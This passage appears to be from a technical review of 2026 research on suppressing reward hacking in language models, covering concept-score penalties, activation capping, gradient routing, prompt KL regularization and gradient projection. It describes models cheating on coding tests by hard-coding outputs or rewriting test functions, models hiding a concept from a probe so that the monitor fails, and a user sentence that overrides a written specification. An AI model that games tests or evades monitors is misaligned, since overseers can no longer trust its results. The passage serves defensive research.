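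The explanation is plausible for a training run because steering, like concept ablation, would let GRPO reinforce any hack that still occurs when the direction is blocked. Steering can also fail because it is too weak or applied in the wrong place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports that steering activations on the prompt gives better combinations of hack rate and accuracy than steering them on the response, so the comparison may not have used the strongest form of steering.

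A model can also evade the penalty through hacks with low shortcut scores. These hacks keep most of their reward, so training favors them over hacks with high scores. Phi-4-mini's hack rate leveled off as α increased, which suggests that the remaining hacks did not survive only because the discount was too mild. They may have had low scores. Plotting the scores of surviving hacks during training would show whether they were low from the start or fell over time.

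Hack rates after training measure how strongly each method suppressed hacking up to that point, but not how long the protection lasts. To compare persistence, an experimenter would switch off the penalty in one run and the steering in another, continue training with the loophole open, and count the steps until hacking returned. There is no obvious reason for the penalized model to avoid hacking indefinitely, because once the penalty is gone, a hack earns a reward of 3.5 again and the model's only protection is that it rarely samples one.

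Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, offer independent evidence that such penalties work. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, they used internal concept scores to penalize reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The penalty suppressed hacking while preserving honest performance, and the effect extended to another task.

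Their analysis also separates two ways in which a penalty can change a model. If c is the cost computed from the concept score of an answer, the gradient of the average cost is

mean(c × ∇log π) + mean(∇c)

where π is the probability of the answer. The c × ∇log π term makes costly answers rarer. The ∇c term changes the activations so that the same answer costs less, which a model can achieve by hiding the concept from the score without giving up the behavior. A trainer can drop the ∇c term by treating the score as a fixed number. GRPO ordinarily treats advantages this way, so Advantage Modification should involve only the c × ∇log π term.

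This matters for a developer who also wants to use the direction as a monitor. When Fel and colleagues let gradients flow through the score, the original probe became much worse at detecting hacks, even though hacking had decreased. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model could still detect them. Without those gradients, the original probe remained largely reliable, although the activations it reads still drift during training. Computing the score on a frozen copy of the initial model avoids that drift. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, the researchers compared a fixed difference-in-means direction, read from such a copy, with probes that they kept updating. At the same level of usefulness, the fixed direction produced less harmful models.

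### Capping activations after training

Meek and colleagues steer Qwen3.5-27B as it generates instead of training it, which avoids the problem of training against a monitor. They test it on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with tests deliberately corrupted so that no honest solution can pass. The model must either cheat, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs, or submit code that fails. In each attempt, it calls tools, edits files and runs tests for up to 120 turns, using roughly 80,000 tokens.

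Their main direction, u, comes from only 24 of the model's own attempts. A second model, GLM-5, labeled the sentence-sized segments that showed hacking and those that explicitly declined to hack. For each class, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the rest of the same attempt from the segment's activation, which removes differences between tasks. They scaled the two resulting vectors to length 1 and subtracted the decline vector from the hack vector, so u points from declining toward hacking.

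Hacking and declining both tend to occur when the model is about to stop thinking and act, and their vectors had a cosine of 0.35. The subtraction is useful because it removes this shared part, though not perfectly. Moving against u still pushes the model somewhat toward finishing its turn, so part of the effect could come from the model giving up sooner.

#### The cap

Plain steering adds the same amount to every activation. Activation capping changes only those that have gone too far. With v a direction of length 1 and p the projection of the activation h onto it, the rule is

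h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v

where τ is the cap. Below τ nothing happens, and above it the projection drops back to τ.

Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 1. The activation (5, 0) has a projection of 3, so the cap subtracts 2v and gives (3.8, −1.6), whose projection is 1. The activation (0, 1) has a projection of 0.8, so the cap leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 2v from every activation would have the same effect on the first but would also move the second to (−1.2, −0.6).

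The technique comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, who used it as a lower limit to keep models close to their usual assistant persona. It cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing benchmark performance. They had to cap several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B) to get a useful effect. Meek and colleagues steered only layer 35, and only on reasoning tokens.

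They expected a cap to suit reward hacking because the model's projection onto u spiked before it made a hacking edit, and the highest value in a stretch of reasoning predicted the hack better than the average did. A cap cuts off the spikes without changing the rest of the reasoning.

#### Results on impossible and ordinary tasks

The test set contains 30 impossible tasks and their original, solvable versions. Each was run twice, so every percentage in the table is out of 60 runs. An optimized vector is trained by gradient descent to make hacking sentences less likely and statements such as "I should not cheat here" more likely.

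| Intervention | Hacks on impossible tasks | Honest submissions | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| u, cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| u, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| u, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| u, adding −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| u, adding −8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |
| Optimized vector, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Optimized vector, adding 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
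| Optimized vector, adding 20 | 0% | 95% | 72% |
| Written specification in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

The drop in hacking is too large to be chance. The 90% confidence interval for the hack rate is 18–37% without steering, and at most 4% for a setting with no hacks in 60 attempts. However, honest submissions can rise by less than hacks fall. With the cap at −8, hacks fell by 24 points but honest submissions rose by only 12, and the share of attempts that ended in neither rose from 13% to 25%.

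Capability is harder to judge because each solve rate comes from only 60 attempts. The difference between two rates of about 75% has a standard error of about 8 points, so the rise to 82% is no evidence of improvement, and a real loss of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Capping changes the activations less than addition does, as intended, but these tasks don't show that the model works better as a result. Averaged over all the settings tested for u, the solve rate was 74.8% with caps and 72.3% with addition, a difference that could be noise.

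*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a UC San Diego thesis, found a much larger loss of legitimate solutions on the same benchmark. Subtracting a "cheating direction" throughout the attempt reduced cheating from 7.8% to 1.0% of 103 tasks, but legitimate solutions fell from 23.3% to 13.5%. That is about seven fewer cheats and ten fewer legitimate solutions. Steering only while the model read the prompt reduced cheating to 3.8% and legitimate solutions to 12.6%. The loss could be because the thesis's method required steering several layers at once, or because its model solved far fewer tasks to begin with. The result is a good reason not to assume that steering has little effect on legitimate solutions in every coding model.

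#### A written specification as the rival

The last row of the table weakens the case for steering, because a page of principles in the system prompt did about as well as most of the vectors and requires no access to activations. The principles include instructions to report impossible tests instead of gaming them.

Meek and colleagues argue that a prompt is easier to undo than steering. They added a sentence to the user's message saying that passing the tests was the only goal and that any rule against it did not apply. This reversed most of the reduction in hacking, although the specification tells the model to ignore such instructions. But they compared only the unsteered model and the model with the specification, and did not give the sentence to a steered model, so they are assuming that steering is more robust. That may well be true of a cap that acts however the user phrases the request,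 but the sentence could also lead the model to hack with a lower projection onto u.

#### Other tasks and other thresholds

They also tried the coding vectors on 309 everyday requests from the School of Reward Hacks dataset, where the vectors still reduced hacking but were much less effective than on coding tasks. The unsteered model hacked on 42% of the requests. Adding −24u reduced this to 28%, and an optimized vector from the coding tasks reduced it to 23%. A vector they retrained with statements better suited to these requests gave the lowest rate, 6%, but 11% of the answers it produced were degenerate, compared with 4% without steering.

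In short stories where a character has a reason to lie, steering the model toward hacking raised the share of lies from 33% to 56%, while steering equally far in the opposite direction lowered it only to 27%. The direction therefore seems to include something broader than cheating on tests.

The thresholds also had to change because activations on the everyday requests were distributed differently, and a cap that rarely acts in one setting may act constantly or never in another. Meek and colleagues set aside 91 further examples to choose new strengths. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) similarly reports that caps on the original Assistant Axis calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages.

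### Why steering failed in one study and worked in the other

Steering reduced Phi-4-mini's hack rate by about a quarter and Qwen3.5-27B's by at least nine-tenths. The two studies used steering for different purposes, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Wu and Tang | Meek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-27B |
| Source of the hacking | GRPO with an open loophole | The released model's existing habits |
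| Typical hack | Replacing the test function | Hard-coding the expected outputs |
| Hack rate without intervention | 99.9% and 78.9% | 27% |
| Original or loophole-free problems solved without intervention | 1.2% and 1.9% | 75% |
| Source of the direction | General sentence pairs | The model's own hacking and declining |

Qwen3.5-27B hacked in a minority of attempts, and its weights were fixed. Phi-4-mini was trained with a reward that kept favoring the hack, and if the steering was on during training, the model could have learned to hack despite it over the 200 or so updates. One direction came from the model's own reasoning on the benchmark used for testing, and the other came from sentences about matters such as support tickets. Any of these differences, or the difference in model size, could explain the gap.

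The last two rows of numbers suggest that steering after training can't make up for practice the model never had. Qwen3.5-27B could already solve most of the tasks, so it could still solve them honestly once steering discouraged the hack. After plain GRPO, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of problems without the loophole, compared with 15.2% for the model trained with the loophole closed. Blocking the hack in such a model would mostly turn hacks into honest failures. A penalty during training changes which answers earn reward, so the model keeps practicing the real task. This is a stronger argument for Advantage Modification than its supposed persistence, and the recovery to 12.0% supports it.

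The concept-direction penalty is applied during training, so it is rarely practical for a model that someone else has already trained. Steering and a written specification can both be used immediately, and Meek and colleagues' results suggest trying the specification first.

To compare the two methods directly, an experimenter would need to train the same model on the same loophole with plain GRPO and with Advantage Modification, over several seeds, and then apply a tuned cap to both trained models. Steering the plain GRPO model would show how much of the penalty's benefit steering can achieve after training, and steering the penalized model would show whether a cap can remove the hacks that the penalty left. The cap's direction should come from different data than the penalty's, because hacks that survive training against a score are the ones that score is least likely to detect.

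## Using a steering vector to sort what each adapter learns

Penalizing the hacks that a monitor or concept direction can detect may teach the model to use hacks that they miss. Gradient routing uses the same kind of detector but doesn't change any reward. The trainer splits the trainable weights into a part to keep and a part to discard, and rollouts that look like hacks update only the part to discard. Deleting that part before deployment should remove the hack. In a 2026 LessWrong post, the independent researcher wassname tried to sort updates between the two parts with a steering vector instead of labels.

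### Gradient routing and absorption

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024). During the backward pass, they multiplied gradients by a mask that depended on the training example, with 1 letting a gradient through and 0 blocking it. The forward pass stayed the same, so the whole network still contributed to every prediction. To remove a capability, they added neurons to a model, routed the gradients from unwanted examples to those neurons during training, and then deleted the neurons.

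The main argument for routing is absorption, the idea that routing labeled examples may also limit what the rest of the network learns from similar examples that nobody labeled. If a developer could label every unwanted example, it would be simpler to leave them all out of the training data. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the labeled examples build features in the discardable part of the network that also help to predict similar unlabeled ones. This reduces the error on the unlabeled examples, so they change the rest of the network less. In one experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension.

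Absorption requires both parts to be active on the same example. Cloud and colleagues did not find absorption in DEMix, which sends labeled and unlabeled text through separate modules. DEMix's discardable module never processes the unlabeled text, so it can't reduce the error on that text.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model learns from unlabeled material in the weights that are kept. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, or 144 million tokens, the finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Spanish text also produced larger relative updates in the discardable weights than in the others, as absorption predicts. But Spanish is much easier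 to tell from English than a hack is from an honest attempt at the same programming problem.

### Routing with a monitor that misses some hacks

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning of language models. Its method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one of which is later deleted. Rollouts that the monitor flags update only the adapter to be deleted, and all other rollouts update both. GRAFT also trains the remaining adapter by itself on separate problems without a loophole, so that it works once the other is deleted.

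Qwen3-8B was trained on an arithmetic puzzle in which it could rewrite the test. The monitor detected only tests that always pass. When training penalized the tests the monitor detected, the model stopped writing them but learned to remove a constraint from the real test, which it did in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, the hack rate after deletion was 1.6% over eight seeds, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning.

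One of their controls, which is relevant to wassname's experiment, let every rollout update both adapters and still deleted one at the end. That model hacked on about 22% of answers, while models trained without any intervention hacked on most of them. So deleting an adapter can remove much of the hacking even if nothing has sorted the hacks into it, although the extra training on problems without a loophole may explain some of the drop.

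The baselines also include preventative steering, so there is a published test of that method in reinforcement learning. Preventative steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model did worse on the task than with GRAFT. The remaining hacking is consistent with the earlier log-odds analysis, in which part of the hack stays in the weights when the vector is removed.

How much absorption contributes to GRAFT is uncertain. A policy that already earns full reward from hacks the monitor detects may have little to gain from other kinds, so training never reinforces them. The adapter to be deleted may also act like an inoculation prompt by making undetected hacks likely enough that they produce only small updates. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. The sorting can also fail. In one toy task, the model earned extra reward for using words such as "indeed"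 and "actually", and the monitor could detect only some of them. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable words, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time.

### A hacking vector in place of labels

GRAFT needs a monitor that detects at least one kind of hack. wassname wanted to avoid labeling any rollouts. The experiment used the environment from *Steering RL Training*, where Qwen3-4B can pass by writing its own run_tests(). The steering vector was the difference in means between cheating and clean solutions to the same problems, using about 20 pairs.

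During training, rollouts that clearly matched this vector updated only a quarantine adapter, which wassname removed for deployment. Uncertain cases updated both adapters.

A full run would have taken more than 40 hours on wassname's single graphics card. To shorten it to five, wassname added four ready-made hacks to each batch for the first 30 steps, alongside about 28 answers from the model itself. The deployed model's hack rates were as follows:

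| Direction used for routing | Deployed hack rate |
|---|---|
| No routing | 0.323 |
| Hacking vector | 0.000 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random vector | 0.094 |

A vector that contrasts vampires with werewolves worked just as well, though it should be unrelated to cheating on programming tests. wassname traced this to the injected hacks, which came from another source, while the honest answers all came from the model in training. A direction could therefore sort the hacks correctly by detecting the text's source. Injecting honest solutions from the same source as the hacks would have reduced the problem, but the mix of answers would still have differed from that in ordinary GRPO.

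The evaluations used only 32 prompts. With one answer per prompt, the random vector's hack rate of 0.094 means three hacks, and a result of zero hacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

### Why a meaningful but irrelevant vector is a stricter control

The comparison with a random vector is only weak evidence that the hacking vector's meaning mattered, because a random vector is easy to beat for geometric reasons. The hacking vector eliminated hacking in the evaluation and the random one did not, so the table would have looked like a success without the vampire vector.

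In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d, which is about 0.02 in the 2,560-dimensional residual stream of Qwen3-4B. Activations on real text vary mostly along far fewer directions, and a difference between two kinds of real text tends to be a combination of those directions. If there were 25 of them, all equally important, the typical cosine between a meaningful vector and any one of them would be 1/√25, or 0.2, ten times as large. A vector about vampires can therefore align with a prominent difference such as the origin of the text, while a random vector mostly does not. In wassname's test, the random vector also lay outside the subspace in which the adapters operated, while both meaningful vectors lay inside it, so the random control differed from the hacking vector in more than meaning.

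Other experiments show meaningful vectors affecting behavior they were not built for. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering can raise the success rate of jailbreak attacks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the behavior the vector targets. The paper attributes this to overlap between the vectors and the directions involved in refusal. In a replication posted in the discussion of *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, the original vector lowered the model's agreeableness score from 77 to 62 and raised its power-seeking score from 19 to 33. With a random vector, the scores were 78 and 24.

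A random vector can test whether an arbitrary disturbance would have the same effect, while a placebo such as the vampire vector can test whether any contrast between real texts would. Chen and colleagues compared SV-Rescue only with a random direction, so even a reliable advantage over it wouldn't prove that the method ranks answers by correctness. ASE's shuffled-label control is closer to a placebo because its directions still come from the model's answers. The equivalent for Advantage Modification would be to discount rewards by a vampire score and see whether hacking still falls. A single placebo might overlap with hacking by chance, so a benchmark should include several, built in the same way as the real vector and from the same number of pairs.

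### The vector as a classifier

wassname then tested the vector without injected hacks, on rollouts the model had produced itself. The test measured how well each direction identified hacks, using a score that gives more weight to precision than to recall:

F = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

Precision P is the share of flagged answers that are hacks, and recall R is the share of hacks that the direction flags. The score is 0.72 when P = 0.9 and R = 0.4, but 0.45 when the two values are swapped. wassname emphasized precision because absorption might handle missed hacks, whereas a false alarm sends an honest solution into the adapter that will be deleted.

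The table compares vectors from handwritten pairs, model-written pairs, and the vampire contrast. The last row uses a direction fitted to the rollouts' true labels, as a rough upper limit for a single direction. The columns show where wassname read the direction.

| Source of the direction | Residual stream | Weight gradients | Adapter's internal activations | Adapter's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
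| Handwritten pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Model's own pairs | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No vector made without labels scored above 0.5. In the weight gradients, the vampire vector did better than the handwritten hacking pairs. The direction fitted to true labels should have scored highest in every column, but it scored below the model's own pairs in the last two, so small differences in this table probably mean little. wassname reports that full training runs confirmed the negative result.

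A better way of reading the gradients might still succeed where a single direction failed. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports an F1 score of 73 out of 100 for a gradient-based detector on Qwen3-4B, even without selecting the best layers. The scores aren't directly comparable, because F1 weights precision and recall equally and the task was logical reasoning instead of programming.

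The F score may also be too strict for routing. Suppose 5% of rollouts are hacks, and a detector flags 80% of them and 10% of the honest rollouts. Its precision is only 0.30 and its F score 0.34, yet the other 90% of honest rollouts still update the deployed adapter. Shilov and colleagues varied false alarms in an appendix, although wassname wrote that nobody had tested how they affect routing. If absorption works, false alarms could do disproportionate damage, because the quarantine adapter would also start to absorb honest skills.

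### Starting two adapters in different directions

The other method uses no classifier. wassname used the hacking vector only to set the starting values of a LoRA adapter, with opposite signs in its two halves. Every rollout then updated both halves. wassname hoped that hacks would mostly change the half that started out aligned with them. For deployment, wassname reset that half to its starting values.

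A starting point could have this effect because of how a LoRA adapter is structured. An adapter computes B(Ax), where x is its input. The gradient for B is proportional to Ax, so a half whose A responds strongly to hacks learns more from them. Suppose A gives 3 on a hack in the quarantine half and 1 in the deployed half, and training changes only B. The update to B is then three times as large in the quarantine half. When the hack appears again, that update is applied to an Ax that is also three times as large, so the learned change in output is nine times as large in the quarantine half as in the deployed half, or nine-tenths of the total.

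Opposite signs alone would not produce this separation. If A gives 3 in one half and −3 in the other, the two minus signs cancel and both halves learn the same thing. The starting values must also differ in another way, such as by giving each half different components of the pretrained weights. LoRA adapters may still not suit this purpose well. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behaviors less cleanly than adapters with their own hidden neurons, probably because two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same weight matrix.

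With the quarantine half active, the trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529. Resetting that half lowered the rate by 63%, to 0.195, and the deployed model solved 17.2% of the problems. A control with the signs reversed ended at a hack rate of 0.22 and solved 15%.

wassname takes the control as evidence that the sign had some effect. But reversing it should have put the hack into the deployed half, and the deployed model hacked only about 2.5 points more. With 32 answers per evaluation, the standard error of that difference is about 10 points, and even four answers to each prompt would only reduce it to about 5. The two-point difference in solve rates is equally uninformative.

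The drop from 0.529 to 0.195 is too large to be sampling noise alone, but it doesn't show that the hack had gathered in the quarantine half. Suppose the model hacked 5% of the time at the start, and each half learned half of the increase in log-odds. Removing either half would then lower the rate from 52.9% to about 20%, close to the observed 19.5%. The 5% is hypothetical, but GRAFT's control without routing shows that deletion can have such an effect in practice. wassname deployed the whole adapter when testing the other initialization methods, so those results can't rule out an even split. Those runs also lasted 40 steps, compared with 30 for the run that used the vector.

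The accuracy figures are also inconclusive. The untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems in the original benchmark, so the deployed half's 17.2% on 32 prompts is weak evidence that it learned to program better. Training used fewer than 1,000 rollouts (30 steps of about 32 each), compared with 51,200 in each run of the original study. wassname says the work was limited by resources and asks readers to weigh the evidence accordingly.

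A more informative test would be to reset the other half of the same trained model, which requires no further training. If the vector had sorted the hack into the quarantine half, the model would keep hacking. If both halves had learned the hack equally, the hacking rate would fall about as far as before. Ward and colleagues ran a similar test on their model, using only the adapter meant for deletion, and found that it hacked. Repeating wassname's training with starting values from the vampire vector would then show whether any separation came from the concept of hacking.

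## Constraining how the prompt is represented, or the direction of the update

GRAFT needs a monitor that detects some hacks, and wassname's experiment needed a vector that could distinguish hacks from honest answers. Two other methods from 2026 need no detector, because they restrict what reinforcement learning can change in the model regardless of what the rollouts contain. Prompt KL regularization keeps the model's predictions on the prompt close to those of a reference model. Trusted-direction projection lets the weights change only along directions that a short period of clean training has used.

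### A penalty on the prompt alone

A language model predicts the next token at every position, including those inside the prompt. GRPO's loss excludes the predictions inside the prompt because the reward applies only to the answer. But every token of the answer depends on activations the model computed while processing the prompt, so training can change that processing even though no term in the objective measures it.

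*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a term that does. For a prompt of n tokens, the loss is in outline

GRPO loss + (λ / n) × (sum over prompt positions of the KL divergence between policy and reference model)

Each divergence compares the two models' full next-token distributions at one position in the prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike GRPO's usual KL penalty, this one doesn't constrain the answer. Because the prompt is fixed text, the trainer can compute the divergence exactly, without sampling, and one pass over the prompt is enough for all the rollouts in a group.

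The paper's abstract reports results on three reward hacking tasks of different sizes, without naming them. The method kept the hack rate under 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. It matched or exceeded standard training's accuracy on the true objective, and required no changes to the reward or the environment. Standard training is the only baseline in the abstract, and training with the loophole closed would be a harder test of accuracy.

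### Steering and swapping activations on the prompt

According to the paper, the penalty works because a model has to represent the task differently before it learns to hack. Two experiments support this explanation.

In the first, steering on prompt tokens "Pareto-dominates" steering on answer tokens, meaning that for any result answer steering can achieve, some setting of prompt steering does at least as well on both hack rate and accuracy, and better on one of them. The abstract doesn't say whether the steering took place during or after training. Steering after training would show that the model's hacking depends on its prompt activations, whereas steering during training would show that intervening on those activations keeps GRPO from reinforcing the hack, which is closer to what the penalty is supposed to do.

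Steering on prompt tokens may also work better simply because a vector there reaches the answer only through attention, while a vector on answer tokens disturbs the model at every token it writes. But in the UC San Diego thesis *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, steering throughout the attempt resulted in less cheating and slightly more legitimate solutions than steering only while the model read the prompt.

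The second experiment runs one model on a prompt, saves its activations at the prompt positions, and substitutes them for another model's activations at the same positions. The second model then writes the answer with its own weights, but attends to the first model's representation of the prompt. The paper reports that these swaps can both transfer and reduce hacking. The prompt activations must therefore carry at least part of what distinguishes a hacking model from an honest one.

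Activations at the last few tokens of the prompt might carry a decision rather than a reading of the task, because by then the model has seen the whole problem and may already have settled on overwriting the tests. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* tests some of these positions separately in models that learned to hack from supervised examples. One layer at a time, the researchers replaced the trained model's activations with the untrained model's, either at the system prompt and the header that opens the user's turn, or at the header that opens the assistant's turn, right before the answer. Replacing activations at the assistant header had the larger effect on reward hacking in most models, but the earlier positions mattered more in models that hacked mainly under the prompt used in training.

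This fits the idea that hacking depends on prompt activations, but much of the effect occurs where it is hardest to tell the model's interpretation of the prompt from its decision about what to do. Swapping only the tokens that describe the task, in a model trained with reinforcement learning, would test the paper's explanation more directly.

### What the penalty leaves free

The penalty constrains the model's predictions directly, but its representation of the task only indirectly. When an answer token attends to the prompt, each layer uses the prompt activations that enter that layer. The last layer's output is used only to predict the next token, so the penalty acts directly on the one set of prompt activations that the answer never uses. Earlier activations could change in ways that affect the answer but cancel out before the penalized predictions. Gradient descent may rarely find such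 changes, but the loss does not rule them out.

A hack might also need no change in how the model reads the prompt. Training could promote a token that opens a hack in the way that the last-layer vector promoted "To" in Qwen. If the boost raises the token from 20% to 65% at the start of the answer, the divergence there is 0.47. At a typical position inside the prompt, where the token starts at 0.01%, the same boost produces a divergence of only 0.0008. The penalty would hardly register the change. (The prediction at the very last prompt position is the answer's first token. If the penalty includes that position, it does restrain the opening word, but averaging over a long prompt dilutes the effect.)

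The run_tests() hack could work this way, since a model could learn to add the same few lines by habit. But how the model reads the prompt also seems to matter, because it hacked much less in the one run where the prompt explained what the function does.

The method would also fail if the reference model already represents the prompt as an invitation to hack, because keeping that representation unchanged would not prevent hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, shows how much a prompt can matter. When the training prompt included a sentence suggesting that the test would pass, the models exploited the loophole at rates near 100%. Without the sentence, hacking almost disappeared in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

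Honest learning could suffer if the task requires the model to interpret the prompt differently, for example when a base model has to adapt to an unfamiliar template. The reported accuracies suggest that this wasn't a problem on the three tasks.

The low hack rates may have another explanation. The same weights process prompts and answers, so a penalty that keeps predictions from changing on any text also restrains the weights in general. A trainer could test this by applying the same penalty to web pages unrelated to the task. If hacking still stayed under 3%, constraining how the model represents the task would not be the reason.

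### The ordinary KL penalty as a rival

Since the usual KL penalty is already part of many GRPO implementations, a developer would want to know whether restricting it to the prompt is any better. In theory it could be. If training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × e^(r/β)

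Suppose a model hacks in 0.09% of its rollouts on a problem it can't solve, and solves another problem honestly 5% of the time, with no hacks. Passing the tests on either adds 3 to the reward. With a KL penalty on the answers and β = 1, the best policy hacks on 1.8% of answers to the first problem, but solves the second only 51% of the time. With β = 0.5, it solves the second 96% of the time, but hacks on 27% of answers to the first. The penalty applies to honest solutions and hacks alike, so it limits both. (GRPO rescales rewards, so these values of β don't carry over to actual runs.) Prompt KL regularization doesn't constrain the answers, so honest solutions could rise to 100%. Hacks could too, unless they need the change in representation that the regularization blocks.

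The formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. A strong KL penalty therefore preserves that model's mix of hacks and honest solutions among the answers that pass, even where training would otherwise have improved it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows this in a setting where training without the penalty reduced hacking. Across ten seeds, raising β to 0.3 removed that reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

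*The Persona Hierarchy Model* compares the ordinary penalty with a more selective one, persona-preserving regularization (PPR), on Qwen3-4B in the run_tests() environment. PPR lets the model learn under one system prompt while keeping its answers under the default prompt close to those it gave before training. Unlike prompt KL regularization, PPR applies to the model's answers, but only those given under the default prompt. The table averages the paper's results over four test system prompts.

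| Training | Accuracy | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Plain GRPO | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| PPR | 44.2% | below 0.1% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the hack completely but left accuracy within a point of the untrained model's, much as the formula predicts for a large β. PPR used the same weight, 0.05, and kept the accuracy gain. The amount of accuracy lost to the ordinary penalty is less certain, because plain GRPO gained only 4.5 points on average. GRPO's accuracy under the training prompt had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and it gained nothing under the default prompt.

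Given these numbers, prompt KL regularization would have to reach higher accuracy than the ordinary penalty at an equally low hack rate, since most trainers already have that penalty and it can beat plain GRPO on hack rate. Ideally, prompt KL regularization would also match PPR, which needs no monitor either.

### Projecting updates onto trusted directions

The formula for the best policy describes only where training ends. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a reason to care about the path training takes. In one experiment, the trainer repeatedly replaced the reference model with the current policy. Each stage multiplies an answer's probability by another factor of e^(r/β), so k stages should have the same optimum as a single stage with β/k. The learned reward model's scores were roughly alike, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements.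 According to the paper, the optimum alone can't explain this difference.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, try to control the route by restricting the direction of each weight update. Their method doesn't steer or project activations. It starts from the total change in a weight matrix since the beginning of training, ΔW, which a singular value decomposition splits into a sum of simple parts. For an input h, each part adds

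σ(v · h)u

to the matrix's output. The vector v determines which inputs trigger the change, u is the direction in which the output moves, and σ is the size of the effect. In most training runs a few parts with large σ account for much of the change.

To see whether hacking alters these directions, they compared the leading u at steps 20 and 80 of training. In a clean run, the average similarity was around 0.8 for nearly every type of weight matrix. In a run that learned to hack, the average was about 0.2 lower, and similarity sometimes fell below 0.1 in the layers that changed most. The gap remained when they compared the five leading directions.

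They interpret this as hacking pulling the model off its normal course, but one would expect the same from learning anything new. Their unprotected run reached a reward of nearly 0.9 through the loophole within about 50 steps, so a model like it would be learning something at step 80 that it wasn't learning at step 20. A clean run might change direction just as sharply if it switched halfway to a new kind of problem without a loophole.

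#### From a clean run to a projection

For the protected runs, they first train the model on clean supervised data for a small number of steps. They decompose the resulting weight changes and keep the K leading output directions of each matrix as the columns of U. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient G of that matrix with

U Λ Uᵀ G

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each direction by its share of the K singular values.

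If a matrix has three outputs, and the clean run moved the first with σ = 3 and the second with σ = 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A gradient column of (2, 2, 2) then becomes (1.5, 0.5, 0), or (2, 0, 0) with K = 1. Concept ablation removes a few known bad directions from the activations, whereas this projection keeps only a few presumed good directions in the gradient and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

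If every update stays in the subspace, the learned change in the matrix's output is always a combination of the K trusted directions. For K = 1, this amounts to one steering vector per weight matrix, whose strength depends on the input. Sinii and colleagues succeeded with one constant vector per layer, which suggests that a model can still learn a good deal under such a restriction.

### How long the projection held

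Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured true reward on held-out problems without the loophole. They compared the projection with plain reinforcement learning, gradient regularization, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Gradient regularization penalizes large or unstable gradients, while SAM favors solutions where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss.

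| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two epochs, the three baselines solved no problems without the loophole, while all the projected models still scored above 0.5. The differences among the projected models are too small to rank them. With 1,498 held-out problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.013 from the choice of problems alone, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

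The table's cutoff also favors the projection. With K = 1, the model did not start hacking within 400 steps, but for K = 5 and K = 10 the paper reports only that it did not start within 200. Each update used 2,048 sequences. If these were individual rollouts, with eight per problem, an epoch took about 95 steps and the second ended around step 190. At the higher ranks, the projection delayed the hacking, and the paper also describes the result as a delay.

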